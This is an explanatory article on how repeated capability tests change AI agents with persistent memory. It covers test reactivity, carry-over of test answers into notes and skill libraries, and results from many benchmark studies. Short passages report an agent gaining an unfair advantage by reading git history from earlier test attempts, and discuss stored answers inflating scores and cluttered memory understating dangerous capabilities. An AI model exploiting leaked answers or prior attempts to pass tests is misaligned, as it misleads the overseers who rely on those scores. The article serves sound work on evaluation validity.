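# How repeated capability tests change AI agents with persistent memory

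## What persistent memory is and why a second test differs from the first

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, together with the software that runs it. Many agents now keep notes, records of past attempts or reusable procedures from one task to the next, and these can include records of tests. Suppose a company buys an agent to do its bookkeeping. In January it tests the agent on 100 sample tasks, and the agent completes 50. After the agent has worked for five months, the company runs the same 100 tasks again in June, and the agent completes 62. The language model inside it has not changed. The agent may have become better at bookkeeping through use, or its files may still hold an account of how it went wrong on task 17 in January. Nobody can tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed to the 12-point gain.

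The company is invented, but developers have run into small versions of its problem. A file can act as memory even if nobody intended it to. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, mentions internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the git history (the log of changes to a code project) from earlier attempts.

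### Fixed weights, changing memory

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a given text. Most agents run on models whose weights stay fixed after training, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of repeated retraining. On its own, such a model carries nothing over from one session to the next. Persistent memory consists of stored notes, records or files that survive from one task or session to the next and can influence later work. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an external store between the model's fixed knowledge and a changing environment. When a task arrives, the agent's software retrieves some of the stored text and gives it to the model along with the task. The model then responds differently because its input has changed, and *Anatomy of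 Agentic Memory* (2026) uses this to distinguish memory from training.

Ordinary products already work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code writes notes for itself by default in local sessions, including notes on corrections it has received. It reads up to 200 lines of its notes index at the start of every conversation. OpenAI's *Memories* describes an optional feature that lets the coding agent Codex carry recurring workflows and known pitfalls into later work. Neither company designed these features to record tests, but a failed test item is a good source of pitfalls. Claude may not record the failure, though, because it decides case by case what is worth saving and, according to the documentation, skips anything it can work out again from the code, including debugging fixes.

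The skill library is the part of persistent memory that holds reusable procedures or code. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the common format: each skill is a folder with a short description, a set of instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent's software shows the model only the names and descriptions, which the model uses to choose which skills to open for a task. People write many of these skills, but agents can write their own. Voyager, which *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists among the systems that learn with frozen weights, built a library of executable skills as it worked. If the bookkeeping agent works out how to reconcile two ledgers in January and saves the procedure, it can use it on any pair of ledgers in June.

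An agent's memory state is everything in its persistent memory at a given moment, and a snapshot is a saved copy of that state. A tester can give the agent a cold start, with empty memory, or a warm start, with the memory it has built up in use. If the company had emptied the memory before both tests, nothing from January could have reached June through memory. But the company would also have learned nothing about the agent's five months of growth, which is in its memory. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, object that developers still mostly evaluate long-lived agents as if they were new, although the agents' state keeps changing while their weights stay the same.

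Some developers fill the memory on purpose before deployment. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the researchers had an agent attempt ten practice tasks and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The software then turned the marked attempts into lessons in the agent's "playbook". Anyone who gives an agent a graded test that writes to memory may do much the same thing by accident.

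### How the first test reaches the second

Researchers describe the change in memory with an update rule. In the form that Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, use, with slightly different letters, it reads:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, fₜ)

Here Mₜ is the current memory state, xₜ the task, aₜ the agent's answer and fₜ the feedback, which may be a grade, an error message or nothing. U is the procedure the agent uses to update its memory. In a simple system, U appends a record of the attempt. In other systems, the model rewrites its notes, merging some entries and deleting others.

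The same rule applies whether xₜ is a customer's job or a test item. The bookkeeping agent starts the January test with memory state M₁. It answers item 1, the update produces M₂, and it answers item 2 with M₂. By the time it answers item 100, the test has updated its memory 99 times. So even the January score is an average over up to 100 different memory states, and a different order of items might have produced a different score. The agent then starts its five months of work from M₁₀₁, while an untested agent would have started from M₁.

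Testers repeat a test to average out chance, which requires that one attempt not affect the next. Dong, Wei and colleagues point out that repeated trials of a task are no longer independent if the agent can read in the second what it learned in the first, so they report their main results with memory off. Other researchers let the agent read its memory during the test but not write to it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), for example, the researchers freeze the memory during the test and never use the test logs in a later update.

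### Test reactivity

Where the agent can write during a test, the quantity of interest is the difference that the earlier test made. This is test reactivity: the change in an agent's later performance caused by having been tested earlier. Let F be a form of the test, meaning a particular set of items, and let S(F, M) be the score on that form with memory state M. Let M⁺ be the memory state after some history of work that included an earlier test, and M⁻ the memory state after the same history without the test. Then:

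R(F) = S(F, M⁺) − S(F, M⁻)

The name is based on a term from health research on people. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* uses "measurement reactivity" for changes that measuring causes in the person measured, such as walking more when wearing a step counter.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent had a twin that did the same jobs from February to June but never took the January test. If the twin scores 57 in June, test reactivity is 62 − 57 = 5 points, and the other 7 points of the agent's gain came from something else. If the twin scores 65, test reactivity is −3 points, meaning the January test lowered the agent's June score by 3 points while everything else raised it by 15. The company has only the agent's scores of 50 and 62, which are consistent with both cases.

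S has to be an average over repeated runs from the same snapshot, because an agent that passes an item once may fail it on the next attempt. With a single run for each twin, a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the twins also removes some influences that remain when comparing January with June. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) warns that the software around a model often updates itself between two test runs without the tester noticing, which shifts the scores. Such an update would affect both twins in June, so it could account for part of the 7-point difference between January and June but would largely cancel out in the 5-point difference between the twins.

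"The same history" means the same jobs in the same order. It cannot also mean the same notes, because a lesson from the January test may change how the agent handles an invoice in March and what it writes down about it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps. The definition counts all these knock-on effects as part of test reactivity. The effect can also fade if the agent deletes or overwrites its January notes before June, and it can change even while the agent is idle. For example, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process named "dreaming" that reviews past sessions and reorganises an agent's memory between sessions.

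### Item-specific and transferable carry-over

A positive R(F) may come from two kinds of learning. Item-specific carry-over, such as a note that the correct total for task 17 is 4,310, helps only on tasks the agent has already seen. Transferable carry-over, such as the ledger procedure, also helps on unseen tasks of the same kind.

*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) shows how the way an agent files its notes can affect a later test. The researchers told a model to take notes on what to improve whenever it received criticism of its writing. After scoring 0 out of 10 on a review, the model wrote a file of structured guidelines for that style. Its file names were supposed to balance the specific and the general, such as "deontological_ethical_principles.txt" rather than "task_123_notes.txt". Guidelines for a style can help with the next piece in that style, while notes on task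 123 may help only if that task comes back.

Parallel forms, which are versions of a test with different items but the same difficulty and precision, make it possible to separate the two in principle. On the old form the agent benefits from both kinds of carry-over, and on a new parallel form only from the transferable kind:

item-specific carry-over = R(old form) − R(new form)

If the tested twin leads by 5 points on the January items and by 2 points on fresh ones, then 3 points are item-specific.

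A gain on the tasks that fed an agent's memory need not mean a gain on new tasks. Dong, Wang and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-8B through a stream of tasks from APIBench, a benchmark on the use of programming interfaces. The model got 80.8% of them right with a memory method named G-Memory and 64.5% without memory. On tasks held out of the stream, it got 67.5% right with the filled memory and 67.8% without memory. The stream was not a retest, so its gain does not measure how much an agent benefits from having seen the same items before.

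How much transferable carry-over matters depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know what this agent can do in June, it should count the 2 points, because the agent really can do more. To measure how much such agents improve in five months of bookkeeping, it has to subtract them. If the company runs a thousand other copies that never took the January test, those copies won't have the 2 points.

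### Training-data contamination and test recognition

Two other effects can make a test score misleading. One is training-data contamination. In the severe form that *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes, the data used to train the model's weights included test items or near-copies, so the model may answer from memorisation. The other is test recognition, in which a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This can happen even on the first test, with an empty memory.

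A cold start removes neither contamination nor recognition. Contamination is in the weights, which both twins share, so it raises both scores and mostly cancels out of R(F), though it may leave less room for memory to improve them. Recognition can overlap with test reactivity. If the agent recognises the June test only because it kept notes on the January one, the earlier test caused the change, and the definition counts it as reactivity.

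### Why both directions matter

An inflated score might lead the bookkeeping company to report that its agent improved by 12 points on the job and to give it harder accounts, even though some of that gain would disappear on tasks the agent had not seen.

Memory can also lower a score. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 33 abstract puzzles that the model GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They ran the puzzles through a memory that the model kept rewriting, with correct solutions available at each step. Over ten runs, the model averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten passes. The researchers attribute the decline to the rewriting, because in their other comparisons keeping the raw attempts worked about as well as keeping the rewritten lessons, or better. Ten passes with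 solutions supplied is harsher than most testing schedules, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary retest. Still, the result shows that exposure to test items can make an agent worse at those same items, even when the correct answers are provided.

For the bookkeeping company, a lowered score means a missed sale or a needless repair. A lowered score is more serious for people testing whether an agent has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, because they need to know the most it can do. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for such capabilities, advised testers to give the model the best available tools and try as hard as possible to draw out what it can do. A memory cluttered by earlier rounds of testing makes that harder, and testers may wrongly take the resulting low score as a sign that the agent is safe. In the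 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once without memory, but with ten passes of memory it failed 13 of them in all ten runs.

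## How test tasks, feedback and failures enter an agent's memory

A test item can change how an agent acts on later tasks through four steps, which the update rule for memory combines into one. The agent's software writes a record of the attempt, condenses it, retrieves it when a similar task arrives, and gives it to the model. These steps can lose the answer to the item, the method for solving it, or both.

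Suppose task 17 of the bookkeeping test asks for the total of a client's unpaid invoices. The ledger lists one invoice for 250 twice. The agent counts it both times and reports 4,560 instead of 4,310.

### One item in four steps

An agent's first record of an attempt is often close to a transcript. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) tested more than ten kinds of agent memory on sequences of tasks. Their template for a stored attempt includes the goal, the sequence of actions and whether the attempt succeeded. For task 17, such a record would hold the wording of the task, the ledger pages the agent opened, the total of 4,560 and the label "failure".

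The software can keep this record as it is or condense it. Luo and colleagues distinguish three levels: storage, reflection and experience. In storage, each entry records one attempt almost unchanged. In reflection, the software turns one attempt into a criticism or correction. In experience, it compares a group of similar attempts and extracts rules much shorter than the attempts themselves. Task 17 could produce the full record, the note "on task 17 I counted an invoice twice" or, together with other tasks that went wrong in the same way, the rule "check for duplicate invoice numbers before adding". Condensing usually removes details of the task, though a careless summary can keep the answer but omit the method.

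When task 17 comes up again in June, the software has to choose what to show the model. A common method converts the new task and the stored entries into lists of numbers, which lie close together if the texts have similar meanings, and picks the closest entries. Wei and colleagues retrieve four by default. A retest repeats a task word for word, which rarely happens in ordinary work, so if the store still holds the old record of task 17, that record is very likely the closest match. Retrieval by similarity therefore favours item-specific carry-over when records of single items are still stored.

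The model may copy a retrieved answer, follow a retrieved rule or ignore both. In ReMem, a design by Wei and colleagues, it can also discard retrieved entries before it acts. It discarded 36.8% of them on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions from many fields, but only 10.8% and 17.5% on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Finding an answer in memory therefore doesn't prove that it affected the score.

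### What different designs keep

The table shows what seven common designs might keep from task 17. The entries are illustrations, since the actual content depends on the model and its instructions.

| Design | What it might keep from task 17 | Carry-over it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attempts | The task, every step and the total of 4,560, with the label "failure" | Item-specific |
| Written reflections | "I counted one invoice in this ledger twice" | Mostly item-specific |
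| Workflows | Nothing from the failure; after a success, the steps for totalling invoices | Transferable |
| General lessons | "Look for duplicates before adding" | Transferable |
| Running cheatsheet | A line about duplicates, which the model may later rewrite | Mostly transferable |
| Executable skills | A program that removes duplicates and adds up the rest | Transferable |
| Plain files | Whatever the agent decides to write | Either |

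Raw records of past attempts can still help an agent with new tasks. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes Memento as storing attempts unchanged and leaving the model to work out the lesson when it reads them. But if the same test item returns, the record still contains the exact answer. Short entries can also preserve answers. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a system named Mem0 extracts single facts and preferences from an agent's interactions. One of those facts could be a test answer, such as "the total is 4,310".

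Written reflections go back to Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent criticises its own failed attempts and reads the criticisms before trying again. The method suits repeated attempts at one task, so the criticisms tend to be about that task, though a general one can still help with other tasks.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) has the model look for sub-routines that recur across attempts and store each one as a workflow with a description. In its online mode, the system extracts workflows from each test task and adds them to memory before the next task. The method learns only from successes, so an agent gains no workflow from a task it fails.

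*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from failures as well as successes. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a short account of the reasoning, and the instructions are meant to keep out low-level details of the task. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of the tasks without memory, 42.1% with raw attempts stored in memory, 44.1% with workflows and 48.8% with ReasoningBank's general lessons. The tasks arrived one after another, so a memory could help only with later tasks, and remembering the answer to a task could add little to the score. A retest on the same tasks might rank the designs differently. The gain from workflows did not carry over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 40.8% of the tasks with them and 41.7% without memory.

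Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage for rewritten lessons over raw attempts. This may be because their memory system kept rewriting old entries, while ReasoningBank only adds new ones.

Voyager's skills are programs, which usually take inputs and so work on new data, but an agent could also save a program that just returns a fixed answer, such as 4,310. Plain files, such as Claude Code's notes, are the least predictable design because a file can hold a transcript, a rule or a program. A tester has to read the files to know what kind of carry-over to expect.

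### What the agent can learn from feedback

If the January test returns no feedback, the agent keeps the wording of the tasks and its own answers, right and wrong. It can still discover a better method during the test, but it has to judge for itself whether the method works. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, built a memory that works without an answer key. They warn that an agent can reuse a faulty method from memory on similar tasks just as easily as a good one.

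When no grade is available, a language model can judge the agent's attempts instead. Ouyang and colleagues use one to label each attempt a success or a failure without showing it the correct answer. If the model wrongly accepts 4,560 as the answer to task 17, the agent may save the double counting that produced it as a successful strategy.

A pass-or-fail grade from the test itself is more reliable but contains little information. A fail on task 17 rules out only 4,560. On a multiple-choice question with four options, though, three different wrong answers reveal the right one. A pass can matter more, because it confirms the recorded answer. If the agent keeps raw attempts, it then has the correct answer to every task it passed, including those it passed by luck. It can repeat the lucky answers in June, and its score may rise even though it has learned nothing about bookkeeping.

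Error output can also reveal what the test checks. *SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a system in which a model revises a skill after an agent fails using it. In one task, the agent had to speed up a website, and the test output showed that the checkout took 916 milliseconds against a limit of 800. Storing the limit could help an agent on that task, while storing the habit of measuring response times could help it on many. The revised skill contained the habit, with instructions to find the bottleneck by measurement, make the smallest suitable fix and rerun the failed check first.

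More feedback does not guarantee a better skill. In one comparison in *SKILLREVISE*, GPT-5.5 began with skills that solved 35 of 86 tasks. After it rewrote them freely for three rounds using the test's feedback, it solved 33. The full system, which first diagnoses the failure and lists what the revision must preserve, solved 53. Part of the gap may arise because the full system keeps the best version it has tried. Both results also come from the same tasks that supplied the feedback, so they mix effects specific to those tasks with effects that would transfer to others.

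Feedback that includes the correct answer gives the agent the most to learn from and copy. If the agent is told that the correct total is 4,310, it can work out that its own total was exactly 250 too high, search for an entry of that size and find the duplicate. It can then save a lesson about checking for duplicates, the correct total, or both.

### Failures as well as successes

The bookkeeping agent failed 50 of its 100 tasks in January, so how failures are handled affects half of what the test could add to its memory.

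Wei and colleagues tested agents whose memory held failed attempts as well as successful ones. They compared the results with their main experiment, which appears to have stored only successes. The table gives the share of tasks completed in two text simulations, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). ExpRAG retrieves similar past attempts and shows them to the model unchanged, while ReMem lets the model remove unhelpful ones.

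| Model and memory | ALFWorld, main experiment | ALFWorld, failures included | ScienceWorld, main experiment | ScienceWorld, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ExpRAG | 59% | 25% | 53% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReMem | 66% | 57% | 58% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ExpRAG | 74% | 76% | 46% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReMem | 92% | 92% | 62% | 69% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that unfiltered failures add noise and make retrieval worse. The two large drops for ExpRAG support this, but each model had only one, and they were on different tasks. Claude's results with several other memory designs barely changed. The drops may have occurred because the model imitated failed attempts, which are still examples in its input despite being labeled as failures.

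Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, found failures much more useful than successes. They had a model revise a skill over up to ten rounds and varied only whether it saw successful attempts, failed attempts or both. They kept a revision only if the score on a separate set of validation tasks did not fall. For each of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, they then chose the skill with the best validation score. In 11 cases this was a revised skill, and all 11 came from runs in which the model saw failed attempts.

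The difference was largest on SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the test tasks with the original skill, 85.8% after revisions based on failures, and 82.2% after revisions based on both failures and successes. Revisions based on successes alone brought no improvement on the validation tasks, and the test score was 47.7%. Across all the runs, only 55 of 388 proposed revisions set a new best score.

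The two studies put different things in memory, and they also used different models and tasks. With ExpRAG, the agent reads the failed attempt itself, while in the experiment by Liu and colleagues it reads an instruction that a model drew from the failure and that then passed a check on other tasks. So the same 50 failures could lower the bookkeeping agent's June score if its software stores them raw, and raise it if the software turns them into tested instructions.

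### The Game of 24

The best-known example of an agent improving during a test is Suzgun and colleagues' Dynamic Cheatsheet, a single running text of methods, code and advice. After each answer, the model uses the current text, the task and its answer to write a new version. A second variant also stores all earlier tasks with the model's answers. Before each new task, it retrieves the three most similar earlier tasks and their answers, and uses them to update the text. The running text tends to carry over lessons that transfer to other tasks, but if the test is repeated, the second variant could also retrieve the old answers.

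In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each exactly once. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Suzgun and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 of these puzzles. It solved 10% with a simple prompt and 19% with the cheatsheet system's own instructions but an empty memory. It solved 93% with the running text and 99% with the second variant.

Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries combinations of the four numbers and the basic operations until one gives 24, and saved it in the cheatsheet. From then on, it only had to reuse the program. There are at most 24 ways to order four numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations from the basic four, and five ways to place the brackets. That makes at most 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions, which a computer can check almost instantly.

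Two other results suggest that the program, rather than memory itself, made the difference. GPT-4o solved only 6% of the puzzles when the software showed it similar old puzzles and its answers to them, without a running text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same cheatsheet system but kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and improved only from 12% to 14%.

The program works for any four numbers, so the gain counts as transferable carry-over, which new items would not remove. If a tester gave GPT-4o the same 100 puzzles again and then 100 new ones, it would probably solve nearly all of both. R(old form) − R(new form) would then be close to zero, even though the first test had greatly changed the agent.

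The program also transfers only to similar problems. With small changes, it could handle five numbers or a target other than 24, but it would not help with a physics question or an invoice. The idea of writing code instead of calculating by hand could help with more kinds of tasks, if the agent stored that idea along with the program. On tests where no single procedure solves every item, GPT-4o gained little from its cheatsheet. It scored 57.1% on GPQA with both the simple prompt and the second variant, and its score on a set of engineering questions fell from 53.2% to 51.2%.

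The jump from 10% to 99% came from GPT-4o, now an old model, and is a poor guide to the size of the effect in today's agents. A current model may well write the program on the first puzzle, so memory would add little. The same effect can still occur on harder tasks whose general solution is difficult to find but easy to reuse.

### Searching skill libraries for test answers

Testers can read skills written in plain text and look for answers in them. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) did this for 106 skill libraries. Their system writes skills for agents that work mainly with electronic health records. Each skill is a text file that states when it applies, what the agent must do and sometimes how to verify the result, with an example. The model that writes the skills sees the correct answers to the development tasks, which the agent learns from, so it could copy those answers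 into the skills.

A second stage limits the gains from copying. The system tests each proposed change on up to 36 other development tasks, half of which the agent had failed before and half of which it had passed. It accepts the change only if new successes outnumber new failures and the previously passed tasks fail no more often than before. This stage uses only pass or fail results. A note containing the answer to one task would normally fix none of the others, so the system would reject it.

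The researchers compared the libraries with the correct answers for all the tasks, including the held-out tasks, which the system never learned from. In the sections on triggers, rules and verification, they found 30 values from particular development tasks, all timestamps or one patient's record number, and all inside examples or illustrations of a format. They found only four matches from the held-out tasks, all general constants such as a conversion factor for calcium and the normal range for potassium.

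The result for the held-out tasks is less informative than it may look, because the system had never seen those answers and could have matched them only by coincidence. The development tasks are the better comparison for a retest, because the agent had worked through them and the skill writer had seen the answers. Thirty values in 106 libraries is a small number, but an agent can read a value in an example as easily as one in a rule.

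The skills also helped on types of task that the researchers had held out entirely, where gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% with its skills and 8.7% without. But when the researchers moved the skills to another health-records benchmark with a different interface, its score fell from 51.5% to 47.2%. The libraries mainly held knowledge of how to operate one system, which transfers to other tasks only if they use that system.

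The acceptance stage probably explains much of this. On new tasks of the familiar types, gpt-oss-120b scored 88.8% with the full system and 40.6% without skills. When the researchers removed the acceptance stage and applied a single proposed change after each batch of tasks, it scored 40.1%. Few agents check their notes this strictly, so the audit is weak evidence about agents that save notes without checking them.

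*SKILLREVISE* sets out explicit rules for what may stay in memory. While the model is repairing a skill, it may use the task, the record of the attempt and the test's visible feedback. The skill or principle that it keeps afterwards must not contain:

- answers or copied solution steps, such as "the total is 4,310";
- names, file paths or values that belong to one task, such as the number of the duplicate invoice;
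- hidden test contents or guesses about them, including expected outputs and unexplained thresholds;
- a repair that applies only to the task that prompted it;
- facts from a task presented as a general principle.

It may contain ways to find the right files, checks on the output format and rules that would work on similar tasks with different data, such as "Compare invoice numbers before adding".

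The researchers read a sample of the stored skills and principles by hand and found no direct copies of answers. They acknowledge that this cannot rule out every leak and that visible feedback can still lead a model to fit a skill too closely to the checks it has seen. The audit covered only what the system keeps for reuse. Raw logs and rejected drafts may contain task details, which the agent could use if it can open those files later.

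A search for known answers can also miss an answer stored in another form. Searching for 4,310 would not find "Subtract 250 from the ledger total", but that instruction solves task 17 and no other. Even a library with no answers can produce transferable carry-over, as with the rule about duplicate invoices, which breaks none of the five prohibitions.

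## How much scores and costs change when tasks are repeated

Item-specific carry-over is most likely to appear when an agent repeats an item right after saving its notes on it, because the task is identical and no later work has overwritten the notes. Dong, Wang and colleagues measured this case in SeqMem-Eval, the framework behind their APIBench results. Qwen3-8B's accuracy often rose by less than 5 percentage points, and sometimes it fell.

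### The same item before and after it enters memory

Dong and colleagues ran two models, Qwen3-8B and MiniMax-M2.7, through six streams of tasks: 132 programming problems from HumanEval, 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 873 engineering and 1,170 physics questions from MMLU-Pro, 911 tasks from APIBench, and 140 household tasks from ALFWorld. The models worked through each stream once, in a fixed order.

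The researchers compared six kinds of memory with no memory. One showed the model its most recent tasks, and another showed it the three most similar past tasks. Three others kept, respectively, a cheatsheet, a set of workflows, and a network of linked tasks and insights (G-Memory). The sixth, ExpeL, kept successful attempts and a list of up to 20 rules that the model drew from its experience.

They call the effect of an immediate repeat "immediate validity", or IV:

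IV = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [Acc(xₜ, Mₜ₊₁) − Acc(xₜ, Mₜ)], summed from t = 1 to T − 1

T is the number of tasks. Acc is 1 if the model answers task xₜ correctly with the given memory state and 0 otherwise. Mₜ is the memory just before the task updates it, and Mₜ₊₁ is the memory just after. If memory updates in a stream of 101 tasks turn eight failures into passes and five passes into failures, IV is (8 − 5)/100, or 3 points.

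The average includes items that the model had already passed, which keeps chance from looking like improvement. Qwen3-8B's answers vary between attempts, so some failures become passes by chance, but about as many passes become failures. Repeating only the failures would have raised the score by chance alone.

Dong and colleagues conclude that many updates are shallow, storing or summarising the latest attempt without extracting anything the model can use. Their published procedures suggest another reason for the small gains, which is that the workflow memory and the simpler version of ExpeL change only after a success. If the model fails an item, its memory doesn't change, and the second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Items it has already passed leave little to improve. Under the published procedures, the model also learns at most whether it passed, so the small gains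 don't rule out much larger ones for an agent that sees the correct answers.

The researchers also repeated items after the model had done more tasks. The gain was often positive at first, but with most methods it then fluctuated or shrank. When memory held only the latest tasks, the model could do worse than on its first attempt once the item had dropped out of memory. Five months of work might therefore remove much of what the bookkeeping agent would gain on an immediate retest, although this experiment used benchmark tasks rather than ordinary work.

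### Gains that disappear on held-out tasks

The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy, in per cent, with two versions of ExpeL. On the stream, the memory fills up as the model works. On the held-out tasks, the model uses the memory it had at the end of the stream.

| Benchmark | Stream, no memory | Stream, one try | Stream, up to three tries | Held out, no memory | Held out, one-try memory | Held out, three-try memory |
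|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 81.8 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| APIBench | 64.5 | 70.6 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 50.3 | 53.6 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 54.2 |
| MMLU-Pro physics | 65.6 | 67.8 | 79.7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 72.1 |
| ALFWorld | 52.9 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |

The three-try version, ExpeL-MT, raised accuracy on the MATH500 stream from 68.6% to 80.2%. On 280 held-out mathematics problems, the model scored 67.5% both with and without the resulting memory.

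Much of the gain on the stream probably came from the extra attempts. When ExpeL-MT fails a task, it writes a reflection and tries again, for up to three attempts in total. On held-out tasks it gets only one. Extra attempts can raise scores a lot even without memory. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026), an agent without memory passed 54.8% of WebArena tasks on an average attempt, but 65.4% at least once in three attempts.

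Across the six streams, ExpeL-MT gained 15.9 points on average and the one-try version gained 4.6. On the held-out tasks, ExpeL-MT's average gain was about zero. A 12.5-point drop on ALFWorld lowered that average considerably, but ALFWorld's held-out set has only 24 tasks, so the drop amounts to three tasks. Without ALFWorld, the average held-out gain was 2.6 points for ExpeL-MT and 1.9 for the one-try version. So some of the learning transferred, but the held-out gains were far smaller than the gains on the streams.

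Useful lessons can also disappear before the agent needs them again. Dong and colleagues tested one held-out engineering question, about how much steam condenses in an uninsulated pipe, at nine checkpoints of ExpeL-MT's memory. At the first five checkpoints, the memory's list of rules included between one and six about heat and steam, and Qwen3-8B answered correctly four times. The stream of tasks then moved on to electrical engineering, new rules replaced the old ones, and the model answered incorrectly at all four remaining checkpoints. The software still retrieved relevant past attempts, so the researchers attribute the errors to the lost rules. They chose this question as an illustration but describe a similar rise and decline across all 96 held-out engineering questions. If the bookkeeping agent's memory works this way, how much it retains in June from the January test depends on the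 kind of work it did in between.

### Three identical runs and two variants

An agent may pass a task both times but need much less work the second time. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both success and the number of tokens (word fragments) the model read and wrote. An agent performed the same task three times, then two variants in which a detail such as a file name or search target had changed.

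The main results cover 12 easy tasks in web browsers and on local computers. Four of the five agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the fifth, Codex, ran on GPT-5.5. The table gives each agent's success rate and mean token use, in thousands.

| Agent | Success rate | First run | Second run | Third run | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 95.0% | 198.7 | 78.8 | 63.6 | 96.0 | 139.8 |
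| OpenClaw | 96.7% | 1,905.1 | 1,058.5 | 1,118.7 | 868.7 | 897.5 |
| Hermes | 65.0% | 355.9 | 271.4 | 226.7 | 234.1 | 298.6 |
| Claude Code | 91.7% | 252.0 | 94.2 | 99.7 | 171.5 | 104.8 |
| Codex | 85.0% | 128.7 | 116.2 | 115.3 | 107.2 | 157.8 |

GenericAgent's cost fell by 68% over the three identical runs. It rose again on the variants but stayed below the first run's cost, which suggests that the agent had saved both details of the task and a method for it.

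It is hard to say how much of the saving was item-specific, because the published results include no run of a variant with empty memory. If an agent with empty memory would also need 198.7 thousand tokens for each variant, then GenericAgent saved 135.1 thousand on the identical task and 102.7 thousand on the first variant, so 32.4 thousand of the saving was item-specific. The same calculation with the second variant gives 76.2 thousand. Because the variants always came in the same order, an increase on the second one could also mean that it was harder or that the agent had lost useful notes. A difference in difficulty is plausible, since four of the five agents used more tokens on the second variant than on the first.

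Jiang and colleagues also ran sequences with three unrelated tasks between the first run and the last. OpenClaw's median cost was 13.1% lower on the last run than on the first when the same task came back, but 22.2% higher when a variant came instead. In individual cases, they found that OpenClaw sometimes memorised the answer or the exact operations, which helps only if the task returns unchanged. GenericAgent's cost was 35.2% lower on the same task and 29.2% lower on the variant, so harder variants alone are unlikely to explain OpenClaw's increase.

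With only 12 tasks, the mean and median can lead to different conclusions. The researchers say OpenClaw barely learned from identical runs, because its median change in cost from the first run to the third was close to zero. Yet its mean cost fell by 41%, presumably because a few expensive tasks became much cheaper. Costs can also be lower for reasons other than memory. Claude Code and Codex reuse stored parts of earlier prompts, which makes repeated text cheaper to process, and the researchers attribute some of the two agents' low costs to this.

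Lower token use doesn't mean more success either. *SEA-Eval* reports one success rate for each agent over the whole sequence, so it doesn't show whether the third run succeeded more often than the first. An agent that gives up early also uses few tokens, and a 15-minute limit cut off long runs by Hermes, Claude Code and Codex. GenericAgent's good results also need some caution because eight of the benchmark's twelve authors helped write the paper that introduced GenericAgent.

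### A second pass with a robot arm

*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs and colleagues, 2026) found large savings when an agent repeated tasks with physical objects. The agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, controlled a robot arm by writing and running code. It had to stack cups, put blocks through matching holes and rebuild a tower of rings. After it succeeded at a task, the researchers moved the objects and asked it to do the task again.

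They repeated the fastest and slowest successful attempts at each of nine tasks. This made 17 attempts, because the agent had solved one task only once. The second passes used 354 tool calls (requests to look, move or run a program), compared with 734 for the first, and took about half the time and a third of the output tokens. Chance alone would tend to make repeats of the slowest attempts faster and repeats of the fastest attempts slower. Sixteen of the 17 second passes used fewer tool calls, so chance is a poor explanation.

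The agent could not reuse the old positions of the objects, but it kept their colours and heights, the right hole for a block and the wrist angle that had worked. Some of this information would help only with the same toys. If the agent had reached its goal by a detour on the first attempt, it tended to repeat part of that detour on the second.

The agent resumed its old session, with the full conversation and all its programs, so Talwar and colleagues call the effect reuse within a session rather than persistent learning. An agent that started a new session with short notes might save less. They repeated only attempts that had succeeded, so their results can't show a rise in the success rate.

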